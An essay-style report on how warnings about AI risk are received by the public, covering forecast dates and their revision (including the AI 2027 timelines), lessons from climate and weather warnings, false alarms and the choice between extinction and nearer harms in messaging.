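Indeed Hiring Lab describes another study that fits this. People estimated how many jobs generative AI would replace, then estimated again after seeing an expert forecast. Japanese respondents hardly changed their estimates when the forecast was for one year ahead. Someone whose first answer was ten percentage points below the experts' raised it by only about 0.3 points. The further ahead the forecast was, the more people moved their estimates towards it.

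Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that people rely more on experts when they are less sure of their own answer. Most people think they know what their workplace will look like next year but not in 2060, so they would rely less on an expert's forecast for next year. This explanation is slightly different from people finding a near date incredible, but in either case a speaker who gives a near date will need to explain why she expects AI to advance so fast.

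Menon and Zhang also describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Zhang had already run three experiments in which she told people about the threat automation poses to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that this neither increased support for policies that would prepare workers nor reduced opposition to globalization. People's views on basic income probably depend more on what they think of taxes and welfare than on when they expect AI to arrive. But stubbornness can't be the whole explanation, because concern rose among people who had read a text.

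The treatment may have been weak, because a year takes up only a few characters in a short text and many readers may have missed it or forgotten it by the time they answered. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment on time, 21.5 per cent of participants couldn't correctly say afterwards when the activities were supposed to happen, even though every item included "tomorrow" or "next year". If a fifth of Menon and Zhang's respondents also missed the date, its measured effect would be about a fifth smaller than its effect on people who noticed it, which could hide a modest effect but not a large one.

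These explanations lead to different advice. If people didn't believe the date, a speaker should give evidence for it. If they didn't notice it, she should repeat it. If their views on policy were fixed for other reasons, neither will help, and she might do better to look for a policy that people with different politics can accept. Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. A follow-up study could give everyone the same near date, explain the reasons for it to only half, and then ask everyone what date they had read and whether they believed it.

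Any such follow-up may also get different results because the public's experience of AI has changed so much since March 2024. People who have watched AI agents do a day's work may find a near date much easier to believe. That experience could also make the date matter less to them, if they feel the change has already begun.

### Making a danger feel close without a date

Giving a date is one way to make a danger feel close, but Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a much stronger one in *The As-If Machine*. They built a system in which a person and an AI model write a story together about how a policy failure would affect that person's life. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system uses the answers to write an opening and plan a plot, then suggests short continuations whenever the participant pauses, which the participant can accept or ignore.

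The first experiment was about cuts to science funding. One group spent about six minutes using a writing system to write about needing a specialist doctor and having to wait 14 months because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new treatment. A third used the same system to write an unrelated story, such as one about meeting a celebrity. The second experiment was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts daily life, and its second group read an expert-written scenario of the attack.

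| How much more the personal story raised | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the ready-made story | 0.36 SD | 0.38 SD |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 SD | 0.90 SD |
| Policy support, compared with the ready-made story | 0.16 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 SD (not significant) | 0.67 SD |

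The stories made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but people became much more supportive of protecting satellites and only slightly more supportive of funding science, if at all. This suggests that closeness alone didn't determine how much people's views changed.

Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the ready-made stories' effects. Compared with unrelated writing, the cancer story made science funding feel about 0.44 SD closer, and the satellite scenario made that problem feel about 0.52 SD closer. But support for science funding was 0.06 SD lower after the cancer story, and support for satellite security was 0.13 SD higher after the satellite scenario. With around 300 people per group, neither difference in support is clearly different from zero.

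The difference in results between the two topics may come partly from the questions. The first experiment measured policy support with two items, and answers barely changed. For the second, Ashkinaze and colleagues used seven sliders from 0 to 100, partly so that people who were already supportive could show an increase. They also expected satellites to be less politically divisive than science funding.

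Familiarity mattered within each topic. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 SD compared with the cancer story and by 0.21 SD compared with unrelated writing. Among those who knew more, it had almost no effect. But familiarity can't explain why satellites did better overall, because about 48 per cent of participants in each experiment counted as unfamiliar with the topic.

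It is hard to say whether AI risk is more like satellite security or science funding. As with satellite security, few people have thought much about extinction from AI. But the topic has become more political, like science funding, as liberals' concern has risen since 2023 while conservatives' has not. A campaign that relies on closeness may therefore have had a better chance a few years ago than it will a few years from now.

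The experiments also don't prove that closeness caused the change in policy support, even for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that closeness, together with people's immersion in the story, accounted for 59 per cent of the story's advantage over the ready-made ones. But they randomized only whether people wrote or read, not how close they felt. Six minutes of writing about a failed satellite network may also teach people how much depends on satellites, which could raise both closeness and support. Participants who have just described how an attack ruined their week may also feel obliged to say it is relevant to their lives.

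In both experiments, a story about the participant's own life made the problem feel closer than a ready-made story did. This may be the most useful comparison for someone writing about AI. A published scenario such as *AI 2027* gives readers far more to picture than a date does, but every reader gets the same story, and it is mostly about AI companies and governments.

### What happened when climate campaigners tried it

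Climate researchers have worried about psychological distance for much longer. Many people used to think of climate change as something that would happen later, to people far away, so campaigners concluded that they should talk about local floods and the present day.

Surveys seemed to support these premises. In 2012, Alexa Spence and her colleagues reported a survey of 1,822 people in Britain in which those who felt climate change was closer were generally more concerned about it. This fits the second premise, but worrying about climate change could instead make it feel closer. The survey also found that people who expected serious effects in distant, poorer countries were more prepared to act, which doesn't fit the usual advice. People may want to prevent a famine abroad even if they don't believe it threatens them.

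Experiments have given less encouraging results than surveys. In two experiments reported in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, Adrian Brügger and his colleagues varied how distant climate change seemed. They argued from construal level theory that making it seem nearer should change which thoughts and feelings people base their decisions on, rather than make them more willing to act. The results roughly fit this prediction. People's decisions depended more on how sceptical they were when they thought of climate change as distant, and more on how afraid they were when they thought of it as near.

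If the same is true of AI, a near date would increase support among people who already fear AI and might reduce it among people who don't, because their lack of fear would then influence them more. If these changes cancelled out, an experiment that compares only averages, as most do, would show no effect.

This is a reason to be careful with Menon and Zhang's result, but the evidence for it is fragile. Brügger and his colleagues found the pattern when they asked people how afraid they were, but not when they tried to make some people more afraid than others. People who say they are afraid also differ from others in ways such as their politics and what they already know, and one of these differences could explain the pattern.

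Later researchers have mostly agreed that making a threat seem nearer does little by itself. In 2023 Anne van Valkengoed and her colleagues reviewed polls and experiments and argued that researchers had overestimated the problem of climate change seeming distant. Most people already thought it was happening now and affecting places near them, and experiments that made it seem closer did not consistently lead to more action.

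The largest test appeared in 2024, when Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tried eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, people saw examples of recent disasters in their own country and wrote about how climate change would affect their community. This strengthened belief in climate change more than any other intervention, but only by 2.3 per cent. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6 per cent, when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation, a task that asks them to think many decades ahead.

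The letter's effect counts against the view that distance is the main obstacle. The letter probably works because it gives people someone to care about, which a near date can't do. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because by 2024 nearly everyone had an opinion on climate change, and many had been through a heatwave or a flood that they blamed on it. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and the public's views on when it might are far less settled. A date may therefore be more likely to change people's minds about AI, if they believe it.

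### From lost jobs to extinction

Menon and Zhang's experiment is the best evidence on dates in AI messages, but it was about jobs. The result could differ for extinction, and there are arguments both ways.

The date should matter more for a job than for human survival, at least to someone who thinks only of herself. Job losses forecast for 2026 would threaten someone who was 50 in 2024, but losses forecast for 2060 would not, because she would be 86 by then and probably long retired. If the date had no clear effect even on people's worry about work, there is less reason to expect a large effect on worry about extinction, which would be terrible in either year. A parent of young children might be nearly as upset by a forecast of extinction in 2060 as by one for 2030.

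On the other hand, people know their own jobs well and have heard warnings about robots for decades, while few have a considered view about extinction from AI. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people's views moved more when they knew less about the topic. Basic income and retraining are also expensive and divide voters, whereas many people who disagree about welfare could agree on safety tests for AI. A small rise in concern might therefore increase support for the tests, unless most people already favour them.

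Disbelief is likely to be a bigger problem for extinction warnings than for predictions about jobs. A reader can imagine AI replacing legal clerks by 2030, even if she thinks the date is too early. If she reads that AI will kill everyone by 2030, she may doubt the outcome as well as the date, and the early date may make the outcome seem more absurd. A speaker who believes in the date may have to convince people of the danger before discussing the timing.

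An experiment with the same design could test this. One group would read that AI might cause extinction by 2030, another that it might by 2060, and a third would read the same warning with no date. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 SD between two dates four times out of five. They should also ask people how likely they think extinction is by each date, because a near date could make people both more worried about the next few years and more doubtful of the speaker.

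Until there is better evidence, a speaker has little reason to choose a date for its effect on the audience. If she expects superintelligence around 2030, she should say so, because people who believe her can then judge how quickly governments need to act. If she expects it around 2060, she has no good evidence that giving an earlier date would win her more support.

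## When the date passes or the forecast changes

A speaker can lose trust over a date even if she honestly expects it. If she says 2030, people will check in 2031 whether her prediction came true. If she changes the date in 2028, some will conclude that she never knew. Whether they are right to doubt her depends on what she meant by the date, and many warnings leave that unclear.

### Four kinds of date

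People who warn about AI use dates in at least four ways:

- A forecast date is when the speaker expects something to happen, usually the point by which she sees an even chance of it.
- A deadline for action is when it becomes too late to prevent it.
- An illustrative date is one that an author picks for a scenario, because a story has to happen at some time.
- A worst-case date is the earliest time at which the speaker thinks the event has a realistic chance of happening.

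Suppose a scientist sees a 10 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2030, her worst-case date, and a 50 per cent chance by 2036, her forecast date. She also thinks governments need three years to negotiate a treaty and put it into force. Her deadline for starting is therefore 2033 if she accepts an even chance of being too late, or 2027 if she accepts only a 10 per cent chance. If she also writes a scenario, she might set it in 2034, the year she considers most likely. A journalist could attribute any of these dates to her.

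Each date means something different once it has passed. If nobody has built a superintelligence by the end of 2030, that fits her view, since she thought there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody would. If nobody has by the end of 2036, that counts slightly against her. If governments haven't started on a treaty by the end of 2033, the danger is as great as before and there is less time to prevent it, but anyone who thought the disaster would come in 2033 will feel relieved.

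Some prominent warnings from November 2026 gave worst-case dates. Croxton reported that experts think superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year" (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026). Mowshowitz wrote that Paul Christiano sees "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months" (*Quickly, There’s No Time*, 2026). People easily forget a "may" or a "potential", so if neither happens by the end of 2027, many will probably remember both warnings as failed forecasts.

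### How a target became a doomsday date

A well-known confusion of this kind began in October 2018, when the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of global warming. In scenarios that stay at or close to that limit, global net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050. The Guardian presented the interim target of 2030 as a deadline in its headline, "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally, but opponents were already quoting 2030 as the year climate campaigners expected the world to end.

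Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, asked campaigners to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030. He argued that climate change was already doing harm and that every half degree of warming would make it worse, with no sudden jump in harm at 1.5°C.

Later in 2019, Shinichiro Asayama and his colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that such deadlines are dangerous and that the IPCC should openly challenge this one. People who reach the deadline and see no collapse may decide the scientists raised a false alarm. Those who still believe in the deadline may decide it is too late to act. Asayama and his colleagues also worried that politicians could use the lack of time to justify drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the planet.

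Supporters of deadlines can reply that this one was less arbitrary than it looks. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people emit, so a temperature limit implies a carbon budget. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes and keep an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last roughly 14 and 10 years.

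Dates also make it harder to put things off. In a study published in 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid students to proofread three texts. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found more errors than those who could hand everything in at the end. But the students lost a dollar for each day they were late, whereas a government that misses an emissions target usually faces no penalty. A date has more force when it is in a law. After the IPCC's report, the British government asked its climate advisers to review its long-term target, and in June 2019 it made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty.

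The objection that there is no cliff edge is weaker for AI. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could take control permanently believes that after some point nobody will be able to prevent the disaster, though nobody knows when that point is.

A date for AI can also be a target rather than a forecast. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed in *AI 2040* to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who remembers only the title could easily take 2040 for a new forecast.

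### Lists of expired predictions

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examined 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. The dates of 48 of them (61 per cent) had passed by the end of 2020. About 43 per cent of the predictions did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did, but predictions that mentioned it were less visible online, perhaps partly because the non-scientists were more famous. Even so, the predictions people are most likely to have seen are often the ones that left out uncertainty and will look worst later.

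Rode and Fischbeck also point out that people only observe an apocalyptic forecast when it fails. For human extinction this is literally true. Suppose that in each of twenty decades someone correctly says there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction in the next ten years. Humanity has a 36 per cent chance of surviving all twenty decades, and anyone alive at the end will find twenty expired warnings. The list would look the same if there had never been any danger, though it does count against anyone who said extinction was certain.

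Similar lists now exist for AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) starts in 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which didn't happen until 1997. The archive sorts predictions into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true, so it can't be used to work out how often AI predictions fail. AI Forecast Ledger (2026) also records successes. By September 2026, it had settled five forecasts, one of which had come true, but five well-known predictions are far too few to generalise from.

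Comparisons of larger sets of forecasts found errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concluded that forecasters had overestimated progress, but not by enough that they should change their views much. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred in the 18 months to October 2026, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have made good predictions.

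A prediction is also hard to grade if the speaker never gave a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises this problem. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", sound like a probability above 50 per cent, but the company didn't give a figure. If the prediction fails, critics can call it a broken promise while defenders call it a reasonable bet that lost.

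### What false alarms do to trust

Weather researchers have measured the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to warnings after false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the role of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting therefore saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20 per cent (20% × $5,000 = $1,000), so good advice to salt will often be followed by a night without freezing.

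PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that the experiment had 354 participants. When the advice followed the economically sensible rule, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64 per cent) were false alarms. Participants who received nine more false alarms, raising the rate to 68 per cent, trusted the advice less, followed it less and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, and a very low rate led to worse decisions, presumably because the advice then missed some freezing nights.

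Telling participants the probability of freezing increased compliance more than reducing false alarms did. Someone who is told there is a 30 per cent chance of ice, and then sees none, knows that this was the more likely outcome. This is a good reason to give a probability with a date in a warning about AI, although nobody has tested the effect in AI warnings.

Studies of real tornado warnings disagree about the size of the effect. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, though residents' impressions of the rate didn't match the records. But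 in 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported that, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action.

Simmons and Sutter's result deserves attention because it is based on deaths rather than on what people tell researchers. But places with many false alarms may also differ in ways they didn't account for, such as how well houses withstand wind. Most people keep listening after a few false alarms, and the effect on how many respond seems to lie somewhere between nothing and a moderate reduction.

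False alarms could weaken extinction warnings more than tornado warnings. People know that tornadoes are real and that some tornado warnings come true, but nobody can point to an earlier extinction warning that did. Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam, is perhaps a closer comparison, because people there had only ever heard false alarms. The town's evacuation alarm has gone off several times by mistake, and the dam has never failed. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that "nobody's coming up". One resident said that she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. This evidence comes from one town, with no comparison group.

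### Changing a forecast before the event

A forecaster who gets new evidence can change her date or keep quiet to look consistent. In a 2020 study by Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn, people used successive snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. Changing the forecast from one day to the next lowered trust somewhat, but less than getting it wrong did. A forecaster who sticks to a date she no longer believes therefore avoids a small loss of trust now but risks a larger one if the date proves wrong.

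People may also read too much into a revision. Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found in 2015 that when experts had raised or lowered a probability, people expected the next revision to go in the same direction. But a forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next month should raise it today, so her next change should be about as likely to go up as down. Someone who hears that an AI expert has moved a date from 2028 to 2030 therefore has no reason to expect a move to 2032 next.

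### What the authors of *AI 2027* meant by 2027

*AI 2027* shows how people can confuse a forecast, a scenario and a title. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, which they defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task, but their median estimates at publication were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the figures.

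| Date of estimate | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Eli Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The authors considered many details of the story unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the authors wrote what they thought most likely on large questions, such as whether AI would share human goals. For details they had to choose something specific, and they gave the particular goals of the AIs in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. The odds shrink quickly as uncertain events are combined, so a story with five independent events, each with a 50 per cent chance, has about a 3 per cent chance of coming true in full.

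After January the forecasts reversed direction and began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Lifland moved his median by a similar amount. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

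The biggest change came on 10 November. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect AI systems that outperform the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their estimates of the probability that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

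In 19 months the authors moved their dates years later and then most of the way back. They had evidence each time, and forecasts that never changed would be more suspicious. But the moves were so large that no one should rely much on a particular year. Less than three months before the November update, even their fastest model put the chance of the acceleration implied by METR's figures at under 4 per cent.

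### What the newspapers made of it

The revisions became news in January 2026, after Kokotajlo posted that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The Independent quoted this post. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called his estimate a deadline, a word that usually means a date by which something must be done.

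An article in the business magazine Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), went furthest, telling readers that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. Even in the darker ending of his scenario, AI doesn't wipe out humanity until about 2030, and in the other ending people survive. The article also gave 2034 as his new date for superintelligence, which suggests a seven-year delay.

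The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with new medians or model outputs, and had credited Kokotajlo with results based on Lifland's assumptions. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 gives a delay of about three and a half years, but comparing his old median with his new one gives about two and a half. The group accepted part of the blame, since it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

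The journalists also had a reasonable excuse. Readers naturally take a single year in a title as the prediction, and few will look for a footnote about medians. Someone who read only the January stories may now believe the authors have given up on 2027, when they have returned to it.

### Was the early date worth it?

The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when he and his co-authors began writing, and his median had moved by only a year when they published, so they don't seem to have chosen the date to frighten people. They argued that concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right. They could also point to Kokotajlo's record, since in 2021 he had written a similar story about the years to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date on the earlier story could mistake it for a slightly garbled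 history.

The group has since checked its predictions, which would have been impossible with a vaguer warning. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project put the range at 70–90 per cent and listed some misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the story described. The group's worst error, at least by the survey it had chosen as a measure, was its prediction of how prominent AI would become in the public's mind.

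Some people who also worry about AI think putting a date in the title was a mistake. They argue that many readers will forget "perhaps a one in three chance" and remember the forecast as either "it will happen in 2027" or "it won't." If life looks normal in 2028, they say, critics will use the title against everyone who warns about AI, including people who always expected a later date. Others reply that short timelines deserve extra attention even if they are unlikely, because they leave the least time to act.

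Both sides have a point, but a more careful title would have reduced the harm without giving up much. The authors could have kept the story and put their medians on the front page from the start, but they added a note about them only in November 2025, when many people had already heard about the scenario.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, hold the rival view that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They avoid the problem by giving no dates. Asked what 2027 will be like, they say it will be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to write scenarios for later years because they think the outcome depends heavily on what people and institutions choose. After a disappointing release in 2025 brought them new supporters, they warned readers not to change their minds over one product. That is sensible, but a view without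 dates is harder to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor have less to lose if theirs is wrong.

By December 2026 the date in *AI 2027* had not passed, so nobody knows how the public will react if it passes without the forecast coming true. The false-alarm studies suggest a modest loss of trust among people who have heard several warnings. The loss may be larger among those who have heard only this one, and heard it as a prediction of the end of the world.

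### When a warning works

Sometimes a warning prevents the disaster it predicts. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated 300 billion dollars or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. In one of the more serious failures, discovered later, a Sheffield hospital's computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome. Many people concluded from the lack of disruption that the problem had been a hoax.

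They had some evidence, since countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted. Defenders of the work answer that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. The repairs probably prevented serious failures, but some organisations probably also paid for repairs they didn't need.

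A quiet New Year was poor evidence of whether the danger had been real. For example, someone might think that a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that a real one has a 90 per cent chance of causing disaster if nobody acts and a 5 per cent chance if people do. If no disaster happens, that person should lower the probability that the danger was real from 50 to 9 per cent if nobody acted, but only to 49 per cent if people did.

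Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* also describes how a forecast can become inaccurate because people act on it. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 30 per cent if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in an expert's forecast prompts enough precaution to lower the risk by half a point. If she forecasts 30 per cent, the risk falls to 15 per cent, half her figure. If she forecasts 20 per cent, the risk falls to 20 per cent and she is right. A reader of the post pointed out that a forecast that matches the resulting risk exists whenever people respond gradually. But the expert has to predict their response to find it, and in this example the accurate forecast leaves the risk five points higher than the inaccurate one does.

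The post's solution is to state the condition the forecast depends on. "Thirty per cent if nobody acts" remains accurate whatever people do next, and adding a figure for the case where they act shows them how much difference they could make.

The year-2000 problem suggests that making a warning conditional protects a speaker only partly. In most of their warnings, engineers said that systems would fail unless someone repaired them, but people forgot the condition or doubted that the repairs had mattered. Voters also seem to give little credit for prevention. In 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although the researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

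Evidence from before the predicted date helps more. An engineer could set an unrepaired computer's clock forward to 2000 and show people what went wrong. No one can run that test on a superintelligence, but researchers can publish cases of weaker systems evading control, so that if disaster is later prevented, it looks less like luck.

The speaker also has to say what would meet the condition, and "if nothing is done" is too vague for that. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its authors had assumed the forecasts didn't. It now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible.

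In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown while predicting that superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If companies do slow down and no such AI arrives by the end of that year, the forecast will not have failed. But critics will suspect an excuse unless the authors have said beforehand what counts as a substantial slowdown, such as a particular cut in the computing power that companies use for training.

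## Naming extinction or naming nearer harms

People who agree about when superintelligence will probably arrive and how dangerous it is can still disagree about which harm to mention first. Some start by saying that AI could kill everyone, while others start with harms closer to most people's lives, such as lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. Researchers have tested this choice more often than most other features of AI warnings, and warnings about extinction have usually done badly. The results are hard to interpret, though, because the messages differed in much more than the harm they named.

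### What changes along with the harm

A speaker who switches from extinction to job losses is describing a much smaller disaster, but also one that most people think is nearer, find easier to picture and have seen in some form before. If her audience responds better, any of these differences could be the reason.

| Harm | Size | How near it seems | How easy it is to picture | What people can compare it with |
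|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | All of humanity | Distant to most people | Hard | Films |
| Someone uses AI to design a deadly virus | Up to billions of people | Unclear | Fairly easy | Covid-19 |
| AI takes most office jobs | Many millions of livelihoods | Near | Easy | Past layoffs |
| A data centre strains a town's water supply | One town | Already happening | Very easy | Droughts |
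| A chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide | One family | Has already happened | Very easy | News reports |

The harm a message names doesn't determine how distant or abstract the message is. A forecast that AI will do all paid work by 2060 is about jobs, but it is distant and abstract. A story about one family on the day they lose contact with the outside world could be about extinction and still be easy to picture. Most researchers have compared typical messages about each harm, so they have usually compared a vast, distant and strange harm with a smaller, nearer and more familiar one.

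### Three positions

Nate Soares thinks people who fear extinction from AI should say so plainly. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argued that listeners notice whether a speaker treats her own concern as sensible or embarrassing, and react accordingly. Someone who talks about a milder danger because she expects to be laughed at may therefore help make the risk of extinction sound ridiculous.

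ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefs British members of parliament about the risk of extinction. With a team of three, it persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. This success may not carry over to the public, because a politician in a private meeting can ask questions for half an hour, unlike someone reading a headline. Nobody knows how many politicians would have backed the measures after a meeting about AI's effect on jobs instead.

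Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, also take extinction seriously. They argue that the public will do more to prevent it if campaigners start with jobs, children and relationships. They give three psychological reasons:

- Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them.
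- People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects. The point about death looks the weakest. It comes from terror management theory, and in 2022 a project involving more than a dozen laboratories failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. They also mention an awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they say changed public opinion. They note that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is why the film worked, people can bear to hear about mass death, and the trouble with extinction from AI is that it is unfamiliar.

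Trippenbach and colleagues also point to online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. They accept that searches are a rough guide to political interest, since people also search out of curiosity.

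A third group thinks talk of extinction does harm. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that the real dangers of AI are those people already face, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography. The *Nature* editorial that Huw Price answered, also from 2023, argued that the doomsday story suits technology companies and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

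Soares and Trippenbach disagree mainly about which message works, and experiments could largely settle that. Hanna and Bender, unlike both of them, think the danger isn't real. If they are right, it hardly matters which message about it persuades more people.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

The third position includes a testable claim, that people who hear about extinction pay less attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi call this the "distraction hypothesis" and made it the main subject of their three experiments in 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the messages would differ in content but sound alike. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

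If the hypothesis were true, people who read about AI ending humanity would have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the two groups.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (5-point scale) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood within ten years (10-point scale) | Not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
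| Impact if they happen (10-point scale) | Not asked | −0.42 (just short of significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The significance levels here are adjusted for the number of tests. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the hypothesis, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because anything alarming about AI makes it seem more powerful.

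This is good evidence that readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence against Hanna and Bender or *Nature*, because they were mostly writing about what governments, companies and the press focus on. A reader can rate both kinds of harm eight out of ten, but a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them, and may be influenced by years of coverage rather than by five headlines.

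Defending that version of the argument requires showing that laws against present harms stalled because politicians were busy with extinction. At least one case suggests otherwise. In the same 2025 session, California passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models and another on companion chatbots.

### Last in two rankings

The evidence that extinction warnings mobilise people poorly comes mainly from two studies. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. A typical respondent saw each message three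 or four times.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important. Jobs ranked first on average, and the messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last. It was last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

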